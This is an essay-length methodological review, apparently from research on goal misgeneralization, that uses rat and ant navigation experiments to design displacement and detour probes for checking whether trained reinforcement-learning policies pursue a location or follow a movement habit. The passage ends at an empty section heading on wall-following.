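Rotating a maze and moving it can together show whether an animal has learned a place, a direction or a turn, though neither test is enough alone. Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews rotated or moved a T-shaped maze in 1949, according to a review by Hamilton, Johnson and colleagues. Their rats learned turns and directions fairly easily but had great difficulty learning a place. Skinner and colleagues repeated the finding in 2003 and argued that Packard and McGaugh's early "place learners" had probably been following a direction.

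The lidocaine injections don't settle this objection. Akers, Candelaria and Hamilton (2007), in *Preweanling Rats Solve the Morris Water Task via Directional Navigation*, note that damage to the hippocampus impairs both place learning and direction learning in a T-maze. Packard and McGaugh's result is good evidence that the rats weren't following the turning habit on day 8, but weaker evidence that they were heading for a place.

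### The shifted pool

The Morris water task is a standard test of spatial memory in rats. A rat swims in a round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface. The pool looks the same all the way round, so the rat has to use objects in the room to tell one side from another. For many years, researchers took success to mean that the rat had learned the platform's exact location.

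Hamilton and colleagues tested this assumption in 2007 by moving the pool after training. Akers and colleagues later used a similar method with 24-day-old rats. Each rat had 24 training trials from four release points around the pool, with the platform always in the same spot. By the last session, the rats found it in four to five seconds on average. After training, Akers and colleagues removed the platform and, for half of the rats, moved the pool sideways by its radius, 75 centimeters. The platform's old position in the room was still inside the pool, but on the opposite side.

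Of the eight rats in the shifted pool, seven went first to the spot where the platform would have been if it had moved with the pool. They also spent more time there than at the platform's original position in the room. When the pool was not moved, six of eight rats went first to the original position. The adult rats in the 2007 experiment had behaved much like the young ones, after eight training trials as well as after 36. In the plus maze, by contrast, more training changed the rats' choice.

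Akers and colleagues interpret this as directional navigation, in which the rats used objects in the room to choose a direction and the pool wall to judge how far to swim. A fixed body turn cannot explain the result, because the rats started from several points in training and from new ones in the probe. Approaching a single cue cannot explain it either, because the wall alone doesn't indicate which side of the pool to search.

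*The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* raises the other reading, that the rats were swimming to a place defined by the pool's edge. The geometry of the test gives this reading some support. The experimenters moved the pool east or west and started the rats at its north or south edge. To reach a spot in the eastern half, a rat must swim southeast from the north edge but northeast from the south edge. No single compass heading works from both, so "direction" has to mean something more flexible here than it does in a plus maze.

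A rat that swims to a place in the pool is pursuing a location, whereas one that follows a heading and stops at a set distance is closer to following a movement rule. The shifted pool shows that the rats were not heading for fixed coordinates in the room. To tell the two remaining explanations apart, an experimenter would have to vary the release point and the shape of the pool, and check whether the rats still arrive at one spot.

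Rats can navigate to a place in the room, but after ordinary training they usually prefer to swim in a particular direction. In *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task* (2008), Hamilton, Akers and colleagues looked for conditions that would favor place. The preference for direction survived extended training, and even training that rewarded swimming to one location in the room wherever the pool was. Rats showed a modest preference for the true location when the pool was filled to the top, so that the wall no longer stood out. Hamilton, Johnson and colleagues found a similar pattern in people using a virtual pool, who followed a direction when the wall was visible and went to the place when it was absent. So the wall, and not only the training, seems to determine whether rats and people search by direction or by place.

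### Ants that run home from the wrong place

Desert ants show that an animal can pursue a place and still miss it after being displaced. An ant of the genus *Cataglyphis* wanders far from its nest in search of food, then runs back in a nearly straight line. It does this by path integration, tracking the distance and direction of its own movements so that it always has an estimate of the way home, called the home vector.

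If an experimenter picks up an ant that has just found food and puts it down some distance away, on open ground without familiar landmarks, the ant doesn't correct for the move. It runs in the direction that would have led home from the original spot, for about the right distance, then searches in loops around the point where the nest should have been. A movement rule such as "run south" could produce a similar run, but it doesn't predict that the ant will stop at about the right distance and start to search. The length and direction of the run also differ from trip to trip, depending on where the ant has walked.

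Path integration can also bring an ant home after it has walked around an obstacle, because its own steps update the vector. Being carried by an experimenter doesn't update the vector, so the same ant may pass a test that disturbs its path and fail one that moves it to a new spot. Rats use path integration too. *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* reports that rat pups as young as 16 days returned to their littermates by routes shorter than their outward trips, even in the dark.

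This problem arises for a trained policy only if its network has a memory, which the game agents of Langosco and colleagues lacked. With such a network, the experimenter has to decide whether to reset the memory when moving the agent, since outdated memory could make a policy that pursues a place look like one that follows a direction.

### Making the reward worthless

Outcome devaluation is the other standard test of habit in animals. The experimenter makes the reward unattractive after training and watches whether the animal still works for it. In a 1981 experiment, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds. In a later test without food, rats made ill after eating the earned pellets pressed less than rats made ill after eating the free ones. The rats' pressing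 therefore depended on what they expected to get for it. Adams reported the following year that rats with much more practice kept pressing even after the earned food had lost its value, and this became the usual sign of a habit.

Devaluation tests and plus-maze tests often give matching results. Goodman reviews several studies in which response learning was relatively insensitive to devaluation and place learning was sensitive to it. In *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze have different sensitivities to devaluation of expected outcome*, Kosaki and colleagues (2018) gave 24 rats the opposite-arm probe twice, once after a meal of the reward food and once after a meal of their ordinary food. Fourteen rats chose the place after the ordinary food, but only 6 did after the reward food. In both cases, the others repeated the turn.

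Kosaki and colleagues take this as evidence that the place strategy depends on the outcome's value and the response strategy does not. That is plausible, but avoidance could produce the same counts. The maze has only two arms, so a rat that had lost interest in the food and avoided its old location would enter the other arm, and the experimenter would record a turning habit. The rats were not significantly slower to reach the end of an arm after eating the reward food, which makes it harder to tell whether they had stopped seeking it.

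Whether a devaluation test classifies an animal's behavior as habitual can also depend on where the animal starts. Goodman describes an experiment by De Leonibus and colleagues in which mice trained until they mostly repeated the turn. After the researchers paired the food with illness, the mice kept running for it from their usual start, as expected if they were acting from habit. But from the opposite start, they relied on the turn less than before.

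Researchers also dispute how reliably practice produces insensitivity to devaluation. In 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that failed to produce it in people through longer training. Because insensitivity is a null result, it can also have causes other than habit. An animal may keep responding because the treatment did not reduce the food's value enough or because it never learned which action produced which food.

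The devaluation test does not apply directly to a frozen policy. A game-playing network that never observes its reward cannot react when the coin stops giving reward, so it would fail the test even if it took a perfect detour to its target every time. Devaluation tests whether behavior depends on an outcome's value, and a network can adjust its actions to reach a location without storing that location's value.

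### Designing probes for a trained policy

A maze with two open arms can produce only two results, so one probe cannot distinguish between a learned turn, direction and place. The experimenter needs either a second probe that separates these explanations differently or a layout with more possible end points, such as the enlarged grid with walls, where each of three rules led to a different square. The experimenter should also use only labels that the probe supports, because "place learner" in the plus-maze literature often means only that the animal did not repeat its turn.

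Researchers should report the stage of training with every result. They can save copies of a network as it trains and run the same probes on each, which would reveal a shift like the one in rats, but they should not assume its direction in advance. *Reversal Learning and Associative Memory Impairments in a BACHD Rat Model for Huntington Disease* (Abada, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) reports a probe on day 8, a day Packard and McGaugh also used, in which 73 percent of the normal rats repeated the turn. These rats had run only one trial a day, for a total of seven instead of Packard and McGaugh's 28, and long gaps between trials favor turns. A day number or episode count therefore describes training poorly without the rest of the schedule.

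Asem and Holland had to limit the number of probes because rats can learn from them, for instance that an arm no longer contains food. A policy with frozen weights does not learn from a probe, so an experimenter can repeat the same probe hundreds of times.

Repeated trials are also needed to find out whether individuals differ. In *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum Does Not Enduringly Disrupt a Response Memory of a Rewarded T-Maze Task*, 12 rats divided about equally between place and turn on day 8. The proportions were the same on day 16, but 8 of the 12 rats had switched. If every rat had chosen at random both times, about six would have switched, and eight or more would have done so in roughly one such experiment in five. One trial per rat at each stage is too few to tell whether the rats had changed strategies or never had firm ones.

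Other evidence suggests that individuals do differ in lasting ways. Goodman reports that rats with high trait anxiety rely more on turns. A single animal can also learn both the place and the response, and Gibson and Shettleworth (2005) found strong learning of both kinds in well-trained rats. For networks, this means training several from different random starting weights, probing each one many times, and reporting each network's results separately. Otherwise, an even split could come from ten networks that each choose at random, or from five that always go to the place and five that always repeat the movement.

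## Displacing the policy and disturbing its actions

A policy that pursues a location should still get there after an experimenter moves the agent or interferes with some of its steps, while a policy that only repeats a learned movement should miss by about as much as the disturbance shifted the agent. This test needs no new obstacles or target, so it is usually the easiest to run first.

The experimenter can start the agent in a new place, move it mid-episode, or replace some of its actions with random ones. For a network without memory, moving the agent to a square mid-episode is much the same as starting it there. But if the network has memory or also receives earlier frames, its input history will contain a jump that never occurred in training.

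*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a systematic way to choose new starting positions. The experiment used BabyAI, a gridworld of rooms where a policy carries out written instructions. The researchers ran a pretrained policy 100 times in each environment to find which rooms it could reach, then started the tested policy at ten random positions in each of those rooms. They measured success on the first attempt. A test for goals also needs to record the path and final position of every run, including failures.

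Reward is a poor substitute for that record. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) disturbed 21 trained controllers of a simulated running robot in 168 trials. A monitor that tracked only reward detected 44 percent of the disturbances, while one that tracked how observations, actions and outcomes depended on one another detected 89 percent.

### Where the criterion comes from

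Von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, illustrates equifinality with the biologist Hans Driesch's finding that a normal sea urchin can develop from a whole egg, half of a divided egg, or two fused eggs. Driesch concluded that a soul-like factor guided the embryo with foresight of the result. Von Bertalanffy replied that any open system, one that exchanges material with its surroundings, must show equifinality if it settles into a steady state. He put "true purposiveness", in which the thought of a future goal directs present action, in a separate category. Therefore, if a trained policy reaches the same end state from different starting points, that does not prove that the network plans for that state.

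Lee and McShea trace their two marks of goal-directed systems, persistence and plasticity, to Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) and Ernest Nagel (1979). Sommerhoff required a system to modify its behavior with respect to its target. Nagel required its internal parts to respond to one another in a way that corrects a deviation. By Nagel's standard, a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl has no goal because it has no such parts.

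### A slope for the end positions

Let d be the distance between the new start and the usual one, and let e be the position where the agent ends up. The experimenter fits a straight line through the runs:

e = a + b·d.

A slope b near 0 means the agent reached the same place from every start, while a slope near 1 means it made the same movement from each new start. The intercept a, which is the fitted end position for the usual start, also belongs in the results because a slope of 0 doesn't show which place the agent reached.

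In a hypothetical experiment, an agent trains in a corridor where it starts in column 10 and finds the reward in column 30, right beside the end wall. In the tests, the experimenter shifts the start by up to eight columns and gives the agent 40 steps. The reward object stays in column 30, but reaching it no longer ends the episode. The experimenter runs the test once with the wall moved to column 60 and once with it in its usual place.

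| Invented policy | Wall | d = −8 | d = −4 | d = 0 | d = 4 | d = 8 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues column 30 | 60 | 30 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 30 | 0.05 |
| Takes 20 steps right, then stops | 60 | 22 | 26 | 30 | 34 | 37 | 0.95 |
| Always moves right | 60 | 42 | 46 | 50 | 54 | 58 | 1.00 |
| Pursues column 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.00 |
| Takes 20 steps right, then stops | 30 | 22 | 26 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.50 |
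| Always moves right | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.00 |

Because the displacements average 0, the slope is the sum of d·e divided by the sum of d². For the top row, the slope is (−240 − 116 + 0 + 124 + 240) / 160, or 0.05.

The experimenter should repeat the run at each displacement and plot the individual runs as well as fit the line, because different behaviors can produce the same slope. The slope of 0.50 in the table comes from a policy with no target, whose longer runs hit the wall. A policy that returned to the target in half of its runs and repeated the movement in the other half would also have a slope of about 0.5.

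The time limit matters too. With only 10 steps, the policy that pursues column 30 would end before reaching it, in columns 12 to 28, and would have a slope of 1.

### Walls that imitate a target

With the wall in column 30, the policy that always moves right gets the same perfect slope of 0 as the policy that pursues the target, because every agent that keeps moving right stops at the wall. Ending the episode when the agent touches the reward has the same effect in a corridor, because any agent that runs into the reward stops there.

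Two remedies are to open the boundary, as in the top half of the table, and to start the agent beyond the target. If the agent starts in column 45, a policy that pursues column 30 turns back, while the other two continue to the wall in column 60. A policy that pursues the end wall, wherever it is, would also continue to column 60. To distinguish that policy from one that always moves right, the experimenter has to let the agent pass through the wall, as Langosco and colleagues did in CoinRun.

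In a two-dimensional level, the experimenter should displace the start both horizontally and vertically and fit a separate slope of final position against starting position for each coordinate. An agent that runs right along its own row until it meets a wall has a slope of 0 for columns but 1 for rows. The wall stops it in the same column wherever it starts, so only the row slope reveals that it has no target position. If the agent ends in a corner, two walls can produce a slope of 0 in both coordinates even without a target.

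Lee and McShea met a similar problem with bacteria. If food is at the center of a petri dish, a bacterium near the edge will tend to move toward it whether or not the food attracts it, because the edge rules out other moves. Their measure of persistence allows for this:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

G is the number of moves that bring the agent closer to the supposed goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the probability that a random move would bring it closer. If 18 of 20 moves bring the agent closer to the goal and R is 0.5, P is 0.8.

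The correction accounts for what a random mover would achieve, but not for what a habit of moving in one direction would achieve. In the corridor, a policy that always moves right scores a perfect 1 from any start to the left of the target and −1 from any start to the right of it. So the measure is useful for comparing a policy with a habit only if the starts lie on both sides of the target.

The experimenter also needs an independent reason to call a place the goal. Lee and McShea measure plasticity by plotting path length against starting distance and dividing 1 by the slope, so an agent that takes the straightest route scores 1. To demonstrate the method on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient, they chose two goal lines arbitrarily and got scores of 0.71 and 0.50. Nothing marked either line for the bacteria, and they calculated each score only from the bacteria that reached that line.

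### Memorized sequences in Atari games

Researchers used disturbances of this kind in the 2010s to detect game-playing programs that had memorized their moves. The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari 2600 games, originally had no randomness, so the same actions always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute, which kept a tree of every sequence of actions it had tried and followed the best one so far. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

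Machado and colleagues countered it with "sticky actions". At each step, the game repeats the previous action with probability ς and otherwise carries out the one the agent has just chosen. With ς at 0.25, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. The average score of DQN, a neural network that learns from the screen how much each action is worth, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and stayed about the same in Space Invaders.

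These programs also learned under the repeats, so the scores compare learning methods rather than frozen policies. An experiment by Hausknecht and Stone (2015), which Machado and colleagues reproduce, is closer to a probe trial. Agents that had memorized their moves did much worse under several mild kinds of randomness. Agents trained with some randomness scored lower in the original games but coped better with the disturbances. Sticky actions soon became common, and *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, turned them on by default.

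According to Machado and colleagues, random starting states are not enough to expose memorization, because everything after the start remains predictable. Programs like the Brute, which memorize action sequences, can learn a separate sequence for each start and still do well. An experimenter should therefore use starts that never occurred in training and also disturb some runs later on.

Sticky actions have their own weakness as a test for navigation habits, because repeating "right" after "right" changes nothing. In the open 9 by 9 grid, a memorized sequence of eight steps right and eight up can go wrong only at the turn, and with ς at 0.25 it still reaches (9,9) in three runs out of four. A rule such as "right if free, otherwise up" reaches (9,9) every time if it has a few extra steps, because it chooses each action from the current square. Success despite repeated actions is therefore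 evidence against a fixed sequence, but not against a movement rule that responds to the surroundings.

Random replacement actions push the agent off its route more effectively, but they can also kill it. In the game Q*bert, one wrong jump takes the player off the edge of a pyramid, so the experimenter should replace actions where a wrong step is harmless.

### States the agent would not have reached

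Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, disturbed the play of trained networks in Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns reward by tracing the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. They let a network play for 100 to 900 steps and then forced 10 or 20 random actions, or had it take over a game begun by a person or a differently trained network. Both methods created situations that the network could have reached but normally didn't. They also altered the game itself, for example by starting the player on a random tile, to create situations that the network could never have reached.

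Starting the network on a random tile was among the most damaging changes. The network mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had traced a single line. Witty and colleagues had trained a separate network with random starts, and it scored 90 percent of what the original network scored from the usual start. Random starts therefore did not make the game much harder, so the original network's failure was a capability failure.

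*Explore-Go* (2024) offers an explanation for failures like this one. A policy that trains only on the states along its own best route can come to rely on accidental features of those states, such as a background color, and then fail in nearby states it could easily have visited. Witty and colleagues gave the network wider experience by starting each training episode with 50 random actions, and its reward nearly doubled in both the games that people had begun and the altered ones.

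Newer and much larger systems have the same weakness. *RoboRecover* (2026) replayed actions to put simulated robots into off-course states, then gave the policy control with the original instruction. On one set of tasks, all six policies succeeded in at least 85 percent of trials from the normal start, but the best succeeded in only 64 percent from the off-course states. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) chose its disturbances deliberately in a test of agents that operate a computer. A second agent took valid but unrelated actions until the screen looked completely different. For a navigation policy, an experimenter could similarly pick the displacements on which the candidate rules disagree most.

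The small navigation agent in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) is closer to the policies discussed here. It converged on habitual paths from different starting locations, even after the researchers moved the reward. Paths from different starts can therefore converge without the agent heading for a current target. Langosco and colleagues modeled an agent with a memorized route, which wandered until it happened to cross the route and then followed it to the end. Given enough time, such an agent would end at the same place from every start and have a slope near 0.

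Path lengths can expose this behavior, since an agent that must first find its usual route travels much farther than necessary. A clearer test starts the agent a step or two from the target, on a side the usual route never passes. A policy that pursues the location goes straight there, while one that depends on the route wanders or goes back to join it.

### Missing goal or missing skill

If an agent starts beyond the target and runs away from it, still jumping over obstacles skillfully, that is good evidence that it isn't pursuing the target's location, provided that it could have recognized the target and turned back. Runs in which the agent freezes, dies or wanders aimlessly are capability failures and should be counted separately. The experimenter should report their number at each displacement, because a slope fitted only to the successful runs can fit well even if most runs failed.

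A matched control helps find the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent freezes in column 45 of the lengthened corridor. The experimenter can start it in column 20 of the same corridor, where every candidate rule predicts a run to the right. If it freezes there too, the unfamiliar corridor is probably the cause. If it runs normally, the lengthened corridor alone isn't the problem, but the agent may still be unable to move left. Training a second network with the new starts, as Witty and colleagues did, can show that a network of that kind can do the task, but not that the policy under test has the skill.

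It also helps to increase the displacement gradually, from squares the agent sometimes visits to squares a few random actions can reach, and only then to places it could never have reached in training. If the agent returns from short distances but not from long ones, it may have lost the information it needs. Lee and McShea asked a person to find a hidden heat source under a metal plate by touch, moving one finger along a grid. The person was looking for the source throughout, but their moves were much more strongly biased toward it within about four grid units, where they could feel the warmth, than farther away.

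## Putting new obstacles in the way

A policy that pursues a location should find another way there if something blocks its usual route. Psychologists have tested animals this way since the early twentieth century. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) counted at least 127 such studies on at least 96 species. Wolfgang Köhler, who placed food behind wire fences, valued the test because the animal has to move away from the food to reach it.

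### Building the test

After training, the experimenter blocks the usual route, leaves another route open, and checks that the first correct move leads away from the target. On a grid, a search outward from the target can label every open square with the number of steps from that square to the target. A correct move is then any step to a square with a lower number.

Suppose a policy has learned to run along row 5 of an open 9 by 9 grid, from (1,5) to a reward at (9,5). The experimenter adds a U-shaped barrier that opens to the left, with a wall in column 7 from row 2 to row 8 and arms along rows 2 and 8 that run back to column 4. An agent that starts inside the U, at (6,5), is three squares from the reward, but its shortest open route takes 17 steps. It has to go back to column 3, past the end of an arm and along the edge of the grid. An agent that follows the rule "right if free, otherwise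 up" gets stuck at (6,7).

If the agent starts at (1,5), a shortest route around the barrier can still begin with a step to the right, so its first move would not show whether it is taking a detour or following the old habit.

The matched control for this test has the same barrier with a gap at (7,5), so every candidate rule predicts a straight run to the reward. The barrier should also look like the walls in training. Kabadayi and colleagues note that animals that have never encountered transparent materials may fail because they haven't learned that they can't pass through them.

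### The cost of a detour

The cost of a detour is the path distance minus the straight-line distance:

C = L − D.

L is the number of steps on the shortest open route. On a grid without diagonal moves, D is the number of steps the agent would need without walls. For the U-shaped barrier, C is 17 − 3, or 14.

Every step on such a grid changes the straight-line distance to the target by one. If a route has A steps away from the target and T steps toward it, then T + A = L and T − A = D, so C = 2A. The U therefore requires seven steps away from the target, while the two-wall pocket in the earlier 9 by 9 example required only one, giving C = 2.

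A single step aside is weak evidence because it can easily happen by chance. If a policy facing a wall steps left 5 percent of the time, it has about an 87 percent chance of doing so at least once in 40 attempts. A particular sequence of seven steps, each with a 5 percent chance, has less than a one in a billion chance of occurring. The experimenter can gradually lengthen the arms of the U-shaped wall to find out how many steps away from the target the policy will take.

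With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a detour of 14 extra steps reduces the value of the reward by only about 1.4 percent. If the time limit leaves enough steps to finish, a policy's failure to take the detour is therefore hard to explain as a sensible way to avoid this loss.

### Direct routes, bumping about and relearning

An agent that reaches the target may have gone around the barrier directly or found the way out by accident. Köhler used the path to tell these apart, expecting a real solution to be one continuous movement and a chance solution to begin with zigzags in front of the barrier. Kabadayi and colleagues describe how an animal might succeed by chance. It bumps into the barrier several times, gives up, wanders past the end, and then sees or smells the food.

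A policy that chooses some actions at random can escape from the U in the same way. The experimenter should therefore record how often the agent hits the wall and how much longer its path is than the shortest one. Runs of 17 and 200 steps both count as arrivals, but only the shorter one suggests that the policy chose the route.

Animal researchers often rely on the first trial with a new obstacle, because later success may come from learning. Hull proposed that failed attempts weaken the tendency to take the direct path until the tendency to take the indirect path is stronger, which would not require the animal to know the layout. For a frozen policy without memory, every trial is a first trial. If a policy succeeds only after further training, the result shows what the training method can teach, and the experimenter has to report it as a test of a new policy.

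An agent that has to relearn after an obstacle moves may still have had a goal. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) note that Dyna-Q, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that practices on a stored model of its environment, needs many training steps to update that model after an obstacle moves and often follows a poor route in the meantime. They added a component that simulates the next few steps whenever the agent is about to do something unsafe. In their gridworlds, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path without more training.

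An agent can also succeed on the first trial without storing the target's position. Kabadayi and colleagues describe robots that repeated a test designed for chicks. After facing the goal through a barrier, each robot had to turn away and choose among four compartments, two of which led to the goal. Of 24 robots, 22 chose correctly, about as well as the chicks, although the robots had no built-in map or record of where the goal was. They relied on sensory feedback and the shape of their surroundings. Wall-following rules, which also get an agent out of a U-shaped barrier, rely on the same information.

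### Blocked paths in rat mazes

In 1930, Tolman and Honzik tested rats in a maze with three paths to food. Path 1 was the shortest and path 3 the longest. Path 2 joined path 1 before the food, so the two shared a final stretch. When a block closed path 1 before the junction, the rats preferred path 2. A block on the shared stretch left only path 3 open.

Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, followed this procedure with 40 simulated rats, training them for 14 days with 12 runs a day. From the second day, 10 of each day's runs had a block before the junction, for a total of 130. On day 15, the block was on the shared stretch for seven runs. A rat with the habit "if path 1 is blocked, take path 2" would now take path 2 and fail. The paper reports that both the real and the simulated rats tended to go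 directly to path 3 after they met the new block.

According to Dewsbury's *Comparative cognition in the 1930s* (2000), Tolman and Honzik considered insight "definitely proved". In three later studies, Gilhousen, Keller and Hill, and Kuo questioned whether insight was needed to explain such behavior. Kuo, a student of Tolman, called words like "insight" and "reasoning" "lazy substitutes for a more careful laboratory analysis". The dispute was about the explanation, and Dewsbury does not say that the three studies failed to reproduce the behavior.

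The simulation shows one way to get the behavior without insight. The simulated rats learned which places connect to which, and a signal spread backward from the food through these connections, weakening at each step. A block stopped the signal, so the strongest signal at the choice point came along the shortest open path. When Martinet and colleagues scaled the maze up four to one and removed a second, coarser layer of the map, the simulated rats no longer had a significant preference between paths 2 and 3, because the signal was too weak by the time it reached the choice point. A policy with a target can therefore fail a long detour after passing a short one.

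Tolman and Honzik's rats already knew all three paths, so the experiment did not test whether they could use a new one. Singer, Abroms and Zentall (2006) tested this with a three-arm maze in *Formation of a Simple Cognitive Map by Rats*. Rats learned that the center arm and one side arm contained food. The researchers then closed the side arms and opened two new alleys from the center goal box, one to each side. The rats chose the correct alley in 49 percent of trials, no better than chance. For another group, the researchers lined the side arms with different materials during training, and 15 of 20 rats chose correctly on their first test. The rats could not see the linings from where they had to choose, so they could not have just approached them. Performance in such a test may therefore depend on what the training environment let the animal learn.

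Attempts to repeat another famous experiment by Tolman's group have mostly failed. In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats on a roundabout path, blocked it, and offered them 18 new radiating paths. Of 53 rats, 19 chose the path that led almost directly to the food's old location. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original. Animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 percent of the experiments. In 32 percent, they favored paths next to the one they had trained on.

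The original scoring makes even the positive result hard to interpret. Tolman and colleagues recorded a choice only when a rat ran to the end of a path, which took 3.5 minutes on average. By then every rat had explored more than one path, so the recorded choices were not first responses to the blocked route. A test of a trained policy should define in advance how far along a path the agent must go to count as choosing it.

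### Rats, people and algorithms in changing mazes

de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, compared nine rats, 18 people and three kinds of reinforcement-learning agent on the same long series of detours. The rats ran on a square platform of 10 by 10 removable sections, and the people moved through a virtual copy. Both first learned to find a hidden goal with every section in place. The researchers then removed sections to create gaps that blocked the direct route. There were 25 layouts, each with 10 trials from different starting points and a limit of 45 seconds per trial.

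The algorithms differed in what they stored:

- The model-free agents stored the value of each action at each location. When a gap blocked the learned route, they tended to stay in the same area and often failed if the new route led away from the goal.
- The model-based agents learned a map of the layout and searched it for a route. They reached the goal most often, but sometimes chose poor routes before they had explored a new layout.
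- The successor-representation agents used a table of expected future visits, like the one in the model by Geerts and colleagues. They made similar mistakes to the model-free agents at first, but learned to avoid dead ends within a few trials.

Rats and people both improved over the 10 trials, and sometimes took nearly the best route on their first attempt at a new layout. The successor-representation agent best explained their choices in 70 percent of human trials and 60 percent of rat trials. On the first five trials of each layout, people's paths were closest to those of the model-based agents.

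The model-based agents came closest to people in overall success, but they were not the best match for people's choices. De Cothi and colleagues conclude that success rates alone can't identify which algorithm best describes an animal. The paths contain more information, especially in layouts that allow many different ones. The agents did worst in layouts where the best moves contradicted those in the previous layout, so such layouts are a good choice for exposing an old habit.

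These results don't predict how a frozen neural network will behave. The simulated agents kept learning during the test, so their improvement over the 10 trials was relearning. The model-free agents also could not detect a new gap until they ran into it, whereas a network that receives an image of the whole maze can respond to a new wall immediately.

### Mazes without loops

A detour test is harder to build in the standard maze environment because the basic form of Kruskal's algorithm produces mazes without loops. Only one route connects any two places, so a block anywhere on the agent's route to the target makes the target unreachable. Winding passages also force the agent to take many steps away from the target during training, so such steps would not be new to it in a test.

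An experimenter can create a loop in a maze by removing a wall. For example, a 7 by 7 grid of rooms without loops has 48 passages and 36 walls between neighboring rooms. Removing any one of those walls creates exactly one loop. If the loop includes part of the agent's usual path, the experimenter can block that part and leave the other side of the loop open.

However, the maze then again has 48 passages and no loop, so the generator could have produced it. For a network that has no memory and receives an image of the whole maze, this "detour" is just another maze, so success only confirms that the network can solve mazes, which the experimenter already knew.

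A better test uses two mazes with the same fork, target and added loop, but with the block on the left branch in one and the right branch in the other. If the block is several squares beyond the fork, the area around the fork looks the same in both. A movement rule that responds only to nearby passages then produces the same turn in both mazes, while a policy that takes an open route to the target has to turn differently.

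The experimenter should also leave the loop fully open in some runs, to see whether the policy takes the shorter side. The policy has never faced this choice, so if it wanders or circles, the unfamiliar loop may be the cause. If the opening creates a shorter route than the usual one, the same maze tests whether the old route has become a habit. Kabadayi and colleagues report that Edward Thorndike's chickens tended to ignore a new shortcut after using a detour 75 to 80 times.

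### Detours as a measure of preference

A detour can also show whether a target affects a policy's choices at all. Researchers working with Alexander Turner, a co-author of Mini and colleagues' study of the maze network, proposed offering an agent several targets that had coincided with reward in training, placed so that going to one takes the agent off the route to another. They argued that if the agent travels farther to reach a target, that target must matter to it.

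Suppose the direct route to a corner takes 16 steps and the route by way of a coin takes 24, so collecting the coin takes eight extra steps. The experimenter can move the coin farther away until the agent heads for it in only half of the runs. The number of extra steps at that point is a rough measure of the coin's influence compared with the corner's.

But an agent that is merely drawn to whatever is near would also leave its route for a nearby coin and ignore a distant one. Changing the distances alone therefore can't show whether the agent is taking the length of a route into account. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict whether their network went there even after they controlled for the number of steps, which suggests that nearness on the screen has some effect of its own.

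The U-shaped barrier can separate the two explanations. With the agent at (6,5), the experimenter puts one coin at (9,5), three squares away in a straight line but 17 steps by the open route, and an identical coin at (1,5), five steps away by either measure. An agent drawn to the coin nearest in a straight line pushes against the wall, while one that takes the shorter route turns left. Without the barrier, both agents go to the coin at (9,5). The experimenter should also replace the coin with an object that never coincided with reward. If the agent goes just as far out of its way for that object, the detour is weak evidence that it is pursuing the coin. Runs with no object there show how often the agent reaches that spot by chance.

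Being close to the goal can also prevent a detour. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* describes how one of Köhler's dogs kept pushing against a small fence when the food was directly behind it. Kabadayi and colleagues list similar findings in chickens, toads, monkeys and human infants, all of which found detours easier when the goal was farther away. The dog's failure is weak evidence that it didn't want the food. If a policy gets stuck against a wall with the target just behind it, the experimenter should move the target back several squares and repeat the test before ruling out that the policy is pursuing a location.

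## Fixed feedback rules that pass the displacement and detour tests

An agent can return to a target after a displacement, and find its way around a new barrier, by following a rule that fits in a few lines. Some of these rules store the target's position but involve no map or comparison of routes. Others contain no target, and the agent reaches it because the walls lead there. Passing both tests is therefore weak evidence of planning, and in some layouts it isn't even evidence that the agent is pursuing a location.

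### Keeping a hand on the wall

The best-known rule for getting through a maze is to put one hand on a wall and keep it there. In the left-hand version on a grid, the agent goes left if it can, otherwise straight, otherwise right, and otherwise back, relative to its current heading.

In a maze without loops, this rule takes the agent everywhere. Each side passage has only one entrance, so the agent follows its walls to the end, comes back to the junction, and enters the next opening. It goes through every passage twice, once in each direction, before it repeats itself. A loop-free 7 by 7 maze has 48 passages, so a full circuit takes 96 moves. The agent therefore reaches the cheese within 96 moves from any starting room, wherever the cheese is.

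A maze with loops contains walls that don't connect to the rest. An agent that follows one connected stretch of wall may circle forever without coming near a target beside a separate wall.

The rule also needs a little memory. *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory* (2026), which compares a new navigation system with classical maze rules, reports that during a trial a wall follower stores its heading and whether it is following a wall. A network without memory can therefore follow this rule only if its observations show which way the agent is facing, so an experimenter should check that they do before listing the rule as a candidate.

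### A wall follower on a small grid

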